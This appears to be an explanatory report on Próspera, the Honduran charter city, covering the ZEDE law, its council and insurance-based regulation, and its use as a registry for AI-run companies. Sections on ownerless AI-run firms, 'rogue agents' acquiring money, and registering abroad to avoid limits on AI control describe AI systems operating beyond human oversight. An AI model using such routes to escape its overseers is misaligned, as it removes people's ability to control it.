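# Próspera and other charter cities as possible hosts for AI-run companies

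## What is a charter city, and why might an AI-run company want one?

A charter city is a new settlement with different rules from the country around it, and a private developer often helps to run it. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is one. Its governing bodies write much of the commercial law that applies there and register companies online. Since 2026 they have also invited AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to form companies through the registry. Legal scholars have argued for about a decade over whether software could run a company with no human in charge. A charter city that writes its own company law could settle that question for the companies it registers, at least while the host country allows it.

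### From special economic zone to charter city

Charter cities resemble special economic zones but are more ambitious. *Special Economic Zones*, a 2019 study by the United Nations trade and development body, UNCTAD, defines a zone as a clearly marked area with infrastructure support and a regulatory regime distinct from that of the rest of the economy. A plain industrial park does not count, because its tenants follow the same rules as everyone else. In most zones the special rules concern customs duties and taxes, and some extend to permits, land or employment. Governments give up revenue in the hope of jobs and exports. By UNCTAD's figures, the number of zones rose from 79 in 1975 to nearly 5,400 in 2018. Zones helped several East Asian economies to industrialise, but many elsewhere stood undeveloped for decades or did little business with local suppliers.

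A firm in an ordinary zone pays less duty on its imports, but it usually remains a company under national law and goes to a national court if a supplier cheats it. The founders of a charter city want to replace much more than the tariff schedule, including the company law and the court.

The economist Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize, proposed charter cities in a TED talk, *Why the world needs charter cities* (Romer 2009). He imagined city-sized zones governed by a coalition of nations. *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (Romer 2010) sets out the reasoning. Poor countries catch up by copying technologies, and they could also gain by copying rules that work elsewhere, such as land titles or tradable fishing quotas. But rules are harder to copy, because changing one for a whole nation means persuading or coercing everybody. Romer's example is Stockholm's congestion charge, which most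 residents opposed in polls. Even after a seven-month trial, only 52 percent voted to keep it. A new city could have the charge from its first day, and people who disliked it would not move there.

Romer proposed that a government pick a nearly uninhabited piece of land, big enough for perhaps 10 million people, write new rules for it and let people opt in. He had Shenzhen in mind, where the Chinese government adopted market rules similar to those of neighbouring Hong Kong. Shenzhen grew from a thinly populated area into a city of about 15 million.

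Romer suggested two ways to run a charter city. One was a city manager with wide powers who answers to elected leaders, much as the head of a central bank does. The other was a partnership with a foreign government, similar to Britain's role in Hong Kong but voluntary on both sides. Investors in roads and power stations need to believe that the rules will hold for decades, and some governments cannot make that promise credibly, so they would rely on a foreign partner that can.

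Honduras adopted the idea without a foreign partner. *Prospectus On Próspera*, a 2021 Astral Codex Ten blog post, gives a second-hand account of the dispute between Romer and Honduran officials. According to Romer, the officials put him in charge of a transparency committee, then negotiated with a company called MKG Group without telling him. He resigned, partly over the secrecy and partly because he wanted a foreign country, not a corporation, to run the zones. The Hondurans said there was no such committee. In 2013, Honduras started a programme under a law creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish). The programme allowed private companies to develop the zones and help govern them.

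The case for a private operator is that the developer buys empty land and hopes to sell it at a large markup, so it does well only if people want to live and work there. That gives it a real incentive to please buyers and tenants, but Romer's designs always had a government at the top. Romer also had an answer to the credibility problem that a private developer cannot give. The developer has to rely on contracts and investment treaties, whose strength is unknown until a hostile government takes office.

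### Why an AI system needs a company

A company has what lawyers call legal personality, meaning it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. This doesn't depend on having a mind or feelings. If two sisters form a company to run a bakery, the company owns the oven, rents the shop and owes money to the flour supplier. When one sister sells her share, the lease continues. If a loaf makes a customer ill, the customer sues the company, and the sisters normally lose only what they put in. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law article, that every part of a corporation can change and it will still be the same corporation in law.

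An AI system has no legal personality. If an AI agent orders flour, the contract binds the person or company it acts for, and if it acts for nobody, the supplier has nobody to sue. An agent may hold the password to a bank account or digital wallet, but it does not legally own the money. Putting the agent in charge of a company solves most of this problem, because the company owns the money and is the party to the contract, while the agent only makes the decisions. Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents* advertises this arrangement as "legal personality, not personhood".

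A good part of the demand for AI-run companies, meaning companies whose day-to-day decisions an AI system makes, could come from ordinary business owners. Arbel and colleagues expect owners to find that they can trust AI agents only so far, and therefore to keep them away from personal bank accounts. Owners can do this by having the agent run a company that holds a limited amount of money.

### Three grades of AI control

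AI-run firms differ in how much of a role they leave to humans, and a rule that catches one kind can miss another.

In the mildest case, an AI system manages the company and humans openly own it. The owners can replace the system, and they lose their investment if it blunders. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form called the "A-corp", with publicly recorded human owners and a digital certificate to prove that a given action was the company's. The US state of Delaware, where many companies register, has a related plan. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company with an AI manager and a single member, who must keep it adequately funded. The member can be a person or another entity. If it is an entity, one has to look further up the chain of ownership to find out whether a human owns anything.

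In a human-fronted firm, people hold the formal posts and the AI system decides. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. But a director can approve whatever the system proposes, and the company's entry in the register looks the same as any other. A firm can also become human-fronted without any filing, if an owner who meant to supervise the system gradually stops doing so. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot determine who controls the companies they charter, and so cannot tell which ones have non-human controllers.

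An ownerless firm has no human owner or member, directly or through other entities, so no person has a claim on its profits or can shut it down as its owner. It is doubtful whether existing law allows this. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite a 2023 essay in *Science*, which Nay co-wrote, arguing that several American states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI agent runs by itself. The lack of a clear bar does not amount to permission, and such a company may still have human owners. At least one much-advertised case is not fully independent. The blog Rentier Digital describes an AI agent called Manfred that has its own limited liability company, for which a human named Conder signed as guarantor. Conder is liable if the company breaks a contract or injures someone.

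### Registering where the limit does not apply

A country could bar AI systems from owning companies, or from spending above a certain sum without a human signature. Rules like these are mostly still proposals. AI Frontiers, an online publication, carried a set of them after a workshop in August 2026 hosted by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield. They include registration for AI agents and restrictions within the financial system, to make it harder for rogue agents to acquire large amounts of money. A Rentier Digital post said Ohio was working on a law against legal personhood for AI but had not yet passed it.

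A firm that wants to avoid such a limit can register somewhere without one. Founders can form a company in a place they have never visited, and courts in many other countries will accept that it exists. LoPucki concluded that it is "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control of companies, because governments compete for registrations and companies can easily move from one legal regime to another.

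In Delaware, the same worry has become an argument for acting first. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that if the United States does not offer AI-run firms a careful and accountable home, the activity will "migrate offshore". Both have a stake in this, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the new form. Still, lawmakers and politicians in different places do seem to be taking different approaches. Forrest and Caravello's reading list for *The Personhood Predicament*, a law firm's podcast episode, includes an Idaho legislative text on AI personhood and a Financial Times piece headed "Argentina invites AI to free itself".

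How much a firm gains by moving depends on the kind of rule it wants to avoid. A country's rule about who may own or manage a company generally binds only companies formed under its law, so a firm can avoid it by registering elsewhere. But if a country caps what an account under an AI system's control may pay out, the cap can also reach foreign companies that bank there. To avoid the cap, a firm would have to move its money and perhaps find new customers, which is much harder than registering elsewhere. LoPucki's "virtually impossible" therefore fits ownership rules much better than banking rules.

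### What a zone adds to an offshore registry, and what it lacks

Many small islands run offshore registries, where foreigners pay to form companies under the island's law. The registrar cannot change that law, so if the law does not provide for an AI manager, a firm that wants one has to wait for the legislature to amend it. If somebody later challenges the firm's contracts, the island's ordinary judges decide the case.

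A charter city can put these powers in far fewer hands. The Star's *A private tech city opens for business in Honduras* reported in 2021 that Próspera had a constitution of sorts, a 3,500-page legal code and its own framework for resolving disputes. A zone with enough authority could write a rule that recognises an AI manager, license the firm, and supply the tribunal that hears any challenge. It could also move quickly because, as Romer said, its founders need to convince only the people who opt in. Próspera's developer takes a share of residents' membership fees, and an operator that earns money from the people and firms it attracts has a reason to be lenient with them, which is an obvious worry for regulators elsewhere.

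The zone is not sovereign. Its powers come from a law of the host state, which the legislature can repeal or a court can strike down. Even while that law is in force, the zone's powers are partial. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2021 that Honduras had refused to exempt Próspera from several national laws, including those on abortion, euthanasia and most gun ownership. A foreign bank or court checking whether a company from the zone validly exists will probably have to consider Honduran law.

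### Próspera in outline

Próspera, on the island of Roatán off the Honduran coast, was the first project approved under Honduras's 2013 programme. According to Astral Codex Ten, in 2021 it had three buildings on 58 acres between a fishing village and a golf course. Its planners wanted to expand to other sites as landowners signed up, beginning with one near the mainland city of La Ceiba.

The name Próspera refers to both a company and a zone. Honduras Próspera Inc., a Delaware company founded by Erick Brimen, develops the land. Brimen came to the United States from Venezuela and worked in finance. Some of the company's money comes from Pronomos Capital, a fund for new cities whose backers include the investor Peter Thiel. Próspera ZEDE is the zone itself with its governing bodies, and its chief official is the technical secretary, Jorge Colindres.

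Hondurans disagree about whether the zone still has any legal basis. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in 2022 and the Supreme Court declared the whole regime unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera was still operating in June 2026, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). On July 17 the minister for economic development, Eddy Ordóñez, signed an agreement with Colindres. According to Pineda's *Próspera* (2026), a hostile editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, the agreement recognises the zone as a go-between with international investors. Pineda asks why the government would lend legitimacy to something unconstitutional, and objects that Próspera will promote investment on indigenous land at Satuyé, in La Ceiba, without first consulting the people there. If that is right, it is hard to reconcile with the principle that people opt in to a charter city.

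Two months after the agreement, another part of the Honduran state acted against Próspera. In September, the state attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, confirmed that his office had filed a criminal complaint against Próspera executives for treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). Próspera responded by asking for talks with the government that would include the state attorney's office (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). That same week, Cruz told prospective investors that the special zones "remain legally void" (*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, 2026).

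## What powers did Honduras's ZEDE law hand over?

The ZEDE law, which Honduras repealed in 2022, was the country's second attempt at charter cities. Congress passed the first law in 2011, for zones called Special Development Regions (REDs, from the Spanish), and the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in October 2012. The most neutral account of this history is in the *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), from a damages claim that Honduras Próspera Inc. has brought against Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank centre that administers arbitrations between foreign investors and states. Honduras Próspera's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) is useful for votes and dates, but the company's lawyers wrote it to win the case.

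### From the first law to the second

On 12 December 2012, two months after the ruling against the REDs, Congress removed four of the Constitutional Chamber's five judges. Of its 128 members, 97 voted for the removal, according to Radio América's *CONADEH registra al menos 19 sentencias dictadas por la CorteIDH*. Soldiers and police surrounded the building during the session. Nobody had notified the judges, who followed the session on television. In *Caso Gutiérrez Navas y otros vs. Honduras* (2023), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the removal was arbitrary and illegal. Congress had the power to review the judiciary's administrative conduct, but had used it to punish judges for their decisions. Honduras accepted responsibility for most of the violations.

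The chamber's decision against a law for purging the police seems to have triggered the judges' removal, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights discusses the two together. There is little evidence that the removals were revenge for the charter-city ruling. President Porfirio Lobo had publicly criticised three of the chamber's rulings that year, but the Inter-American Court's official summary does not name them. Most of the chamber that had rejected the first charter-city law was gone when Congress tried again.

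Congress tried again six weeks later. On 23 January 2013 it passed amendments to articles 294, 303 and 329 of the Constitution, which allowed zones under special regimes with their own courts. Amendments need the votes of two-thirds of Congress in two successive sessions, and Congress ratified these on 30 January. It passed the detailed statute, Decree 120-2013, on 12 June, and the statute took effect on 6 September. Honduras Próspera reports votes of 110 to 13 for the amendments and 102 to 26 for the statute. It says the new zones differed from the REDs in several ways, including being expressly subject to Honduran foreign policy.

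In January 2014 a lawyer acting on her own behalf challenged the amendments and the statute together. The national prosecutor's office, headed by the one constitutional judge whom Congress had left in place, asked the Supreme Court to reject the challenge, and on 26 May the court upheld the whole framework. Honduras Próspera treats the ruling as having settled the matter before it invested. That is a fair point, but Congress had remade the court's constitutional bench by illegal means. The company's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) calls the court that ruled the other way in 2024 "stacked", and much the same complaint could be made about the 2014 court.

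### Where a zone could go, and who had to agree

The new article 329, in the National Congress of Honduras' *Decreto No. 236-2012* (2013), lets only Congress create zones. Congress must do so by a qualified majority, after voters give two-thirds approval in a plebiscite. No plebiscite is needed where population density is below the rural average calculated by the national statistics institute.

The exception turned out to matter more than the rule, because in article 39 of the statute Congress approved in advance the thinly populated parts of municipalities in every department along the Caribbean and the Gulf of Fonseca. A landowner there could bring a property under the regime by making a declaration before a notary and entering it in the zone's register. One could object that this leaves the constitutional rule without effect, since Congress never has to consider any particular zone.

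Próspera was created by this shorter route. On 29 December 2017 the company applied to the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP, from the Spanish), which oversaw all the zones, to create a zone on Roatán, where it had secured rights to acquire 188 acres. CAMP certified the zone the same day. The ICSID tribunal's account mentions no plebiscite and no vote in Congress on Próspera itself. Honduras Próspera cites a June 2019 resolution from the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock as evidence of welcome, but the village passed it eighteen months after the zone was certified.

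People next to a zone also had reason to want a say because article 28 let the zone expropriate land in the state's name for its own development or expansion, if CAMP agreed and the owner received compensation. The owner could contest this in arbitration at the zone's expense, but could not get an order halting the process in the meantime. Article 43 protects land that indigenous and Afro-descendant peoples hold under government titles. It also confirms that Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which requires governments to consult indigenous peoples, applies inside the zones. Pineda's objection about Satuyé therefore has a basis in the ZEDE law.

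### CAMP and the Technical Secretary

CAMP was to have 21 members with international reputations in business, non-profit work, academia or government. The President of Honduras appointed them and Congress ratified the appointments. The committee could start work once it had 12 members. It could delegate whatever powers it chose to a standing commission of five.

Each zone also had a Technical Secretary, who had to be Honduran by birth. CAMP appointed the secretary for a renewable seven-year term and could remove them. Residents proposed the candidate in densely populated zones, while the "promoters or organizers", meaning the developer, did so in thinly populated ones such as Próspera.

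The secretary ran the zone and enacted its rules. CAMP could reject any rule, disapprove of the secretary's conduct or dismiss the secretary. The secretary could suggest measures to CAMP but could not veto its decisions. Neither the President nor Congress could veto an ordinary zone rule, such as one on companies or contracts. CAMP appointed Próspera's secretary on 21 August 2018, and the secretary issued the zone's charter and bylaws two days later.

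Honduras Próspera argues from this structure that Honduras kept "oversight and ultimate control". It calls CAMP and the secretary "national authorities", and the tribunal's summary uses the same label. The label is accurate for the first appointments. After those, the decree gives the elected government very little control over CAMP, which filled its own vacancies (Bell (2013), *Official ZEDE Statute, Unofficial English Translation, and Commentary*, prints the text beside an English version). Article 11 sets no term of office for members and no procedure for dismissing them. It does not require them to be Honduran, although the secretary they supervised had to be, and it does not bar people with a financial interest in a zone.

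The statute required CAMP to help the zones meet their objectives faster as well as regulate them. Honduras Próspera says CAMP invited the company's founder to the capital in 2016 and pitched the programme to him. The main outside check was a yearly audit of the zones' revenue by an international firm that CAMP chose. The auditors' reports went to the President and Congress. If either objected to what a zone was doing, the obvious remedy was to change or repeal the law for every zone.

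### Rules, including company law

A zone's rules ranked below the Constitution, Honduras's treaties, the ZEDE statute and a short list of national laws. The list is in article 41, which begins "only the following national laws apply". It covers the national symbols, the territorial sea and, provisionally, criminal law.

The commercial code is not on that list. A zone could therefore decide what a company is, who may own or manage one and what the register must record, as long as the secretary enacted the rule and CAMP approved it. The zone had to publish its rules but could do so online, and only those that needed Congress's approval also had to appear in the official gazette. This is probably the most valuable power in the statute for anyone who wants to register an AI-run firm, although the statute has no clause about forming companies and does not mention software.

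Article 6 allowed any "natural or legal person" to take part in a zone, which excluded an AI system but not a company managed by one. Under article 3, acts and contracts made in a zone had full force in the rest of Honduras, and abroad according to rules of reciprocity. Registering a company is presumably such an act, so Honduran courts and banks would have had to accept a zone company while the law stood, but the Honduran Congress could not require foreign banks to do the same.

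### Courts, taxes and police

The zones were to have their own courts, which would follow the common-law tradition of England and the United States unless the zones adopted another. The Judicial Council, which administers Honduras's courts, appointed the judges from a list of ten candidates proposed by CAMP. CAMP also set the courts' structure, their powers and the judges' terms. Foreigners could serve as judges until enough Hondurans had the training. A separate court was to protect individual rights, and CAMP decided how many members it had. If an international court ordered Honduras to pay for an abuse inside a zone, the zone had to cover the cost.

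Private arbitrators, rather than these courts, would have decided most business disputes. Article 20 made arbitration compulsory for contract and property disputes unless both sides signed a waiver, and the loser could only apply to annul the award. So if a supplier claimed that an AI-run company's contract was void, arbitrators would normally decide the case and a zone court would enforce the award. According to Honduras Próspera, however, the Supreme Court did not set up the zones' special jurisdiction until June 2021, so Próspera had no zone court to enforce awards for its first three and a half years.

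Zones collected their own taxes. Income tax could not exceed 12 percent for individuals or 16 percent for companies, and value added tax could not exceed 5 percent. CAMP chose which taxes a zone would use. Twelve percent of the revenue went into trusts, split equally among the judiciary, projects chosen by Congress, projects chosen by the executive, municipalities and the armed forces. If a company made $100 in profit and paid the maximum rate, the zone would collect $16 and put $1.92 of it into the trusts.

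The law treated a zone as outside Honduras for customs purposes. Firms imported goods duty-free, but paid whatever Congress decided when they sold into the rest of the country. Zones also ran their own ports and airports, had no exchange controls and could set their own monetary policy. They could borrow, but without a state guarantee.

Article 22 of the ZEDE law required each zone to set up its own police, criminal investigators, intelligence service, prosecutors and prisons, all with exclusive authority inside its borders. These institutions would suit a small country, and may be more than a developer with a handful of buildings would want.

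### What Honduras kept

Under article 329 of the constitution, national law still governs sovereignty, the application of justice, defence, foreign relations, elections, and identity documents and passports. The National Congress of Honduras' *Ley Orgánica de las Zonas de Empleo y Desarrollo Económico (ZEDE)* (2013) adds territory to this list in its first article.

This list is hard to reconcile with the much shorter one in article 41. "The application of justice" is the difficult item, because it is unclear what national law still governs in that field if a zone has its own judges, prosecutors and prisons, and its civil courts follow a foreign legal tradition. The amendment requires Congress to approve such traditions beforehand. A court that wanted to narrow the zones' powers could have started with the phrase "the application of justice", without striking anything down.

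Under article 41, Honduras's Criminal Code and related statutes apply only until a zone has criminal laws of its own or adopts another country's by reference, with Congress's approval. Until then, the zone's police and prosecutors enforce Honduran criminal law. The Spanish wording could mean that only borrowed codes need approval, but the more natural reading, given how much else the Constitution reserves in this area, is that Congress has to approve either kind.

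The crimes listed in the article include money laundering. A zone could therefore have let a company register without naming its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, but could not have legalized money laundering through that company.

Congress also kept some control over employment. At least 90 percent of an employer's workers had to be Honduran and receive at least 85 percent of the wages. A zone could change these shares only in exceptional cases and with Congress's approval. The rule was meant to secure local jobs, but it would not secure any at a firm with no human staff.

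### How long the law was meant to last

The drafters knew investors would worry about what the next government might do, so article 329 requires a two-thirds vote of Congress, 86 of 128 members, to change or repeal the ZEDE statute. Once a zone has more than 100,000 inhabitants, its residents must also vote in a referendum. Próspera was never near that size, so only the two-thirds requirement applied to it, and Congress repealed the statute in 2022.

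Article 45 was supposed to limit the effects of a repeal. The statute would stay in force for as long as any "legal stability" contract with a resident or investor provided. In Bell's translation, the article adds: "The transition period may not be less than ten (10) years". The rights of residents and investors were to remain in effect during that time. Ten years from the April 2022 repeal would be April 2032.

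It is unclear who gets the ten years of protection. Honduras Próspera presents them as a minimum for everyone, separate from any contract. The tribunal's summary combines the sentence on the transition period with the one on stability contracts, making ten years the minimum term of such a contract. A small company that never signed one would be protected until 2032 under Honduras Próspera's reading, but might have no protection under the tribunal's. The wording supports Honduras Próspera's reading, because the sentence on the transition period refers to residents and investors in general. The tribunal's paraphrase should not be given much weight, because it was only background to a different question.

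A bigger weakness is that the ten-year transition period appears only in the statute. The Constitution protects the two-thirds rule but has no transition period, so the majority that can repeal the statute can arguably repeal article 45 too.

In its request, Honduras Próspera claims that Honduras promised a much longer period of legal stability, fifty years. The figure comes from an investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait, which entered into force in January 2016, and appears in neither the amendments nor the statute. Under article 16 of the treaty, as the company quotes it, the three constitutional articles and the ZEDE law will remain as guarantees "for a timeframe of not less than fifty (50) years".

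A Kuwaiti investor could invoke that directly, but Honduras Próspera, as an American company, has to rely on a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles one party to the best treatment that another receives. The clause, in article 32 of the ZEDE statute, automatically gives people and companies in the zones any better treatment that Honduras grants under an international trade agreement. The words "any better treatment" help the company, but the rest of article 32 is about customs and sales taxes, and a treaty to protect investments is not obviously a trade agreement. The statute has also been repealed, so the company needs something else to keep the clause in force. In its 2025 memorial, the company also argues that it can use a similar clause in CAFTA-DR, the free trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic.

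The last guarantee is a contract, the Agreement for Legal Stability and Investor Protection of 9 March 2021. The parties amended it that November, the month of the election that brought a hostile government to power. It guarantees that the company's rights against discrimination, its treaty rights and, more broadly, "law and policy" will remain stable, and it provides for ICSID arbitration of claims for money.

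The ICSID tribunal and Honduras Próspera describe the agreement's end date differently. According to the tribunal, the agreement runs until the "earliest" of 15 January 2064 or ten years after the statute's repeal. According to the company, it runs until the "latter" of 15 January 2064 or ten years after the last change to the statute or its repeal. The protection would therefore end in April 2032 by the tribunal's account and in January 2064 by the company's. Both cite the same contract, so one of them has presumably misdescribed it. The tribunal has not ruled on the point, and it says Honduras "allegedly" agreed to the promises in the agreement.

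Honduras denies that the agreement binds it. The Technical Secretary signed it, which Honduras Próspera describes as Honduras signing through the secretary. Article 12 authorises the secretary to conclude stability agreements, and these would offer little protection if they did not bind the state that might change the law. But the same article makes the secretary the legal representative of the zone, not of the republic. Article 4 also requires a zone's contracts to state that Honduras is not liable for the zone's debts or financial commitments. Under the statute, the developer proposes the secretary, so the company was relying on a promise from an official it had the right to nominate.

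The agreement covers Honduras Próspera and its majority-owned or majority-controlled affiliates. It does not cover a company that an outsider registers in the zone. Such a company has only the ten years of protection in article 45, unless it has its own stability contract or can rely on the Kuwaiti guarantee.

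## How does Próspera write and enforce its own rules?

A nine-seat council makes Próspera's rules, and the developer chooses four of its members. Firms in certain industries can pick which country's regulations to follow, or write their own. Compulsory insurance largely takes the place of a licensing agency, and private arbitrators, rather than judges, decide most disputes.

### The council and the developer

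The ZEDE law gave control of each zone to its Technical Secretary, but Próspera's secretary has little freedom to act alone. Under the zone's charter as revised in September 2019, the secretary can use governing powers only after the Próspera Council approves, and must then carry out what it approved (Próspera ZEDE, *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws of "Prospera ZEDE"*, 2026). Five votes are enough to suspend the secretary for any reason, unless CAMP objects within 45 days.

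The secretary holds one of the nine seats, the developer chooses four members, and residents will eventually choose the other four. Landowners choose two of those last four until the zone has more than 6,000 residents per square kilometre. Members serve seven-year terms, with no term limit.

Landowners, including companies, used to have one vote for every square metre they owned, so a company with ten hectares had 100,000 votes. That rule expired on 22 August 2025, and the council now decides whether and how landowners vote. Members elected under the old rule could stay on the council until 2032.

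Seven of the nine seats were filled in March 2026, according to *Honduras Próspera* (2026) on Erick Brimen's website. The Próspera ZEDE site lists the members as the secretary, four people chosen by the developer and two chosen by property owners, so the two empty seats are evidently the residents' seats. Brimen counts 255 physical residents and 2,144 e-residents, who join online without living there and cannot vote.

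Since the developer also nominates the Technical Secretary, it has a say in filling five of the seven occupied seats. It probably had some influence over the landowners' two seats as well, because it was buying land while votes were allotted by the square metre. A member the developer chose may own shares in it, and this does not count as a conflict of interest as long as the shareholding is public.

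Brimen, the developer's founder, is also the council's secretary (a different post from Technical Secretary). An ordinary meeting has no quorum unless he or someone he designates is there, and anything the council decides in his absence is void. Selecting a replacement would require all six other sitting members to attend and agree, and the developer chose three of them.

### Who can change a rule, and who can block it

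Under the charter, every kind of rule needs six votes out of nine seats, even if some seats are empty, so an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against. The steps after the vote depend on the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | What it covers | CAMP's time to object |
|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | The zone's own constitution | 45 days |
| Statute | General law, such as company law or tax | 60 days |
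| Regulation | How to apply a statute, including rules that firms propose | 15 days |
| Ordinance | Temporary measures, which lapse after 12 months unless the council renews them | No review |
| Resolution | Contracts, fees and the zone's internal affairs | No review |

A rule takes effect if CAMP doesn't object in time. The zone's 2019 land law took effect this way after 60 days, and the legislative record on the Próspera ZEDE site lists several other early statutes as automatic approvals. CAMP expressly approved a few, including a 2020 statute on private security. The period starts only when someone at CAMP receives the text, so the committee has to exist for a rule to pass this way, even if it never replies.

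With every seat filled, the developer's four members could not pass a rule by themselves, but they could block any rule because the other five would be one vote short. With two seats empty, any two members can block a rule. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2021 that deadlock suits the developer, which had already written the laws it wanted. The council adopted its main legal code in December 2018. The Star reported in March 2021 that the zone would start considering applications from residents that summer.

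Residents can repeal rules directly only once Próspera has 10,000 residents. Each new rule would then go to a vote within seven days, and a majority of everyone entitled to vote could strike it down. Repealing an older rule would take two-thirds. Residents can hold a referendum on changing the council only if six council members agree, or after 35 years if the zone's ombudsman calls one. Any change to how members are chosen can then affect only one seat every seven years.

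Brimen defends the appointed seats, saying they protect long-term decisions from short-term politics. A company that wants predictable rules may well agree. For now, people who live in the zone and dislike a rule can do little except complain, sue or move out.

### The company that runs the services

A private company called the General Service Provider runs most of the zone's daily administration. Its contract can last up to 50 years, and it earns fees and a share of the taxes. The charter bars it from running police or courts, holding the zone's money, or reviewing its own performance. The council needs six votes to end such a contract.

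In February 2026 the provider was North Bay GSP, Inc. Trey Goff signed Próspera ZEDE's *Extensión indefinida del nombramiento y designación de asistente del gerente de ZEDE* as the company's president. He had been Próspera's chief of staff when Astral Codex Ten interviewed him in 2021. The blog described the provider as a likely subsidiary of the developer. Whatever the exact ownership, the company that runs the zone's services has ties to the company that develops its land.

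### A borrowed common law

Under the common law, judges build up rules case by case. A new zone has no past cases, so Próspera wrote down rules that had developed elsewhere. According to Brimen's website, the Roatán Common Law Code draws on the restatements of the American Law Institute, which summarise what American courts have decided, and on American model codes for commerce and business.

The code covers private law, such as contracts, property and injuries. A firm has to keep its promises, take reasonable care and pay for harm it wrongfully causes. The zone has separate statutes on matters such as tax, labour and the coral reef, but a shop or a software company faces few rules specific to its trade.

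"Reasonable care" is vague until somebody decides what it means in a particular case, and the General Service Provider, a private company, has started writing rules that define it. A July 2025 policy set out what the provider would enforce against builders in two districts (Próspera ZEDE, 2025). The policy applies to builders who follow Roatán's local rules and to those who rely on the common law alone, including any who chose it to avoid a rulebook. It cites a section of the code under which following the custom of the community is relevant to whether someone was careful.

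### Choosing which rules to follow

Some industries carry more risk, and firms in them make what Próspera calls a regulatory election, meaning a choice of the rules against which others will judge them. Frazee, in *Regulated Industries*, one of a series of guides on Próspera's help site, lists ten:

- agriculture, food and construction
- finance and insurance
- health
- energy, manufacturing, mining and waste management
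- private security

Firms outside the ten industries do not make an election. An AI-run company would therefore need to make one to lend money or trade securities, but not to sell software. Within the ten industries, the duty applies to people and companies that exercise independent or professional judgment, but Próspera exempts those who only carry out someone else's specific instructions. A firm that is unsure whether the duty applies to it can ask the council.

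A firm's first option is to follow the rules of Honduras or of another place on a list of about thirty, which ranges from Norway to Dubai. The firm takes on all the rules for its industry, including local ones, so it has to name a town as well as a country. A builder, for example, might choose Houston, Texas. The legal test is whether the firm follows the rules in good faith. Houston's inspectors won't travel to Roatán, so Frazee's *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries* suggests hiring a retired one to swear that the building would have passed.

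Houston's building code assumes that Houston's officials will enforce it, but in Próspera the builder may be paying the inspector. Frazee also advises firms to describe their business as narrowly as they can. A company with cash machines, for example, would call itself a "credit intermediation" business to avoid the rules for banks. This is sensible advice to a client, but it shows that the rules a firm faces depend heavily on how it describes itself.

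A firm can also write its own rules. Frazee, in *Petition for Optimal Regulation*, sets out the procedure:

1. The firm presents its petition at a public council meeting, with the full text of the proposed rules.
2. It shows how an outsider could check compliance, and proposes an objective way to measure whether the rules work. It also agrees to cover any liability that Próspera incurs by approving them.
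3. The council can accept or refuse on any legitimate ground of public policy. Acceptance takes six votes.
4. CAMP then has 15 days to object. If it doesn't, any similar firm can elect the same rules.

A firm that petitions in good faith can operate under its own draft rules while the council considers them, even though no public body has approved them. It still needs insurance. Frazee mentions no deadline for the council's decision.

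If a firm doesn't choose a set of regulations, only the common law applies, and the penalties are heavier. A firm that wrongfully causes $100,000 of damage can owe $300,000. Its officers, directors and shareholders can also be personally liable, up to their last year's pay or their investment, whichever is greater. A shareholder could therefore lose their investment and owe the same amount again. An AI-run firm with no owners would have no shareholders to pursue and might have no paid officers, which would weaken the deterrent.

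Finance is the one industry with its own public regulator, the Roatán Financial Services Authority, but the authority has power over a firm only if the firm's chosen rules or insurance policy provide for it. Frazee says foreign financial networks may insist on an "incontestably public regulatory authority". According to Próspera (2025), the trust that holds the zone's revenue chose a set of local rules called Próspera Fintech Regulation A, as did its trustee, Motus.

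### Insurance in place of a licence

A firm needs official approval for its choice of rules only if it wrote them itself. In practice, it gets permission to operate from an insurer. According to Frazee's *Regulatory Insurance Explained*, every full-time resident, whether a person or a company, must carry "regulatory insurance". E-residents need it only if they work in one of the ten industries. The basic policy covers at least $20,000 and costs at most $260 a year. A health business needs $500,000 of cover, for which the insurer of last resort may charge up to $7,080 a year. A mining company needs $3 million of cover. Small farms, builders and food businesses are exempt from the industry cover.

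An applicant describes the service and the premises and submits the CVs of the people responsible. It also names an expert who will certify that it follows its chosen rules, and discloses any hazardous activity. The insurer may call a meeting, and then usually issues an interim policy, which lets the firm open quickly but gives the insurer wide discretion to inspect or suspend it.

Over the next three to six months an auditor studies the business and recommends permanent conditions. After that, the firm's expert typically certifies compliance every quarter, and the auditor makes random checks about twice a year, usually with up to a week's notice. The firm pays for both. An expert who certifies falsely can owe three times the resulting damage. If the insurer cancels the policy, the firm can no longer operate legally.

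The Charter Cities Institute's *Prospera, ZEDE Legislation and More* expresses sympathy for the idea in theory, arguing that people behave better when they bear the consequences of what they do. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to demand safety. It also earns premiums only from firms that open, so it has less reason than a public agency to delay a safe product.

Regulation by insurers works best when there are several, each with its own money at risk. Próspera advertises a "market of regulators" and illustrates it with four insurance companies, labeled A to D, next to a monopoly authority. Frazee's guides name only one insurer, Próspera Insurance Company LLC, an affiliate of the General Service Provider. It is a captive insurer, meaning that policyholders join the association that owns it.

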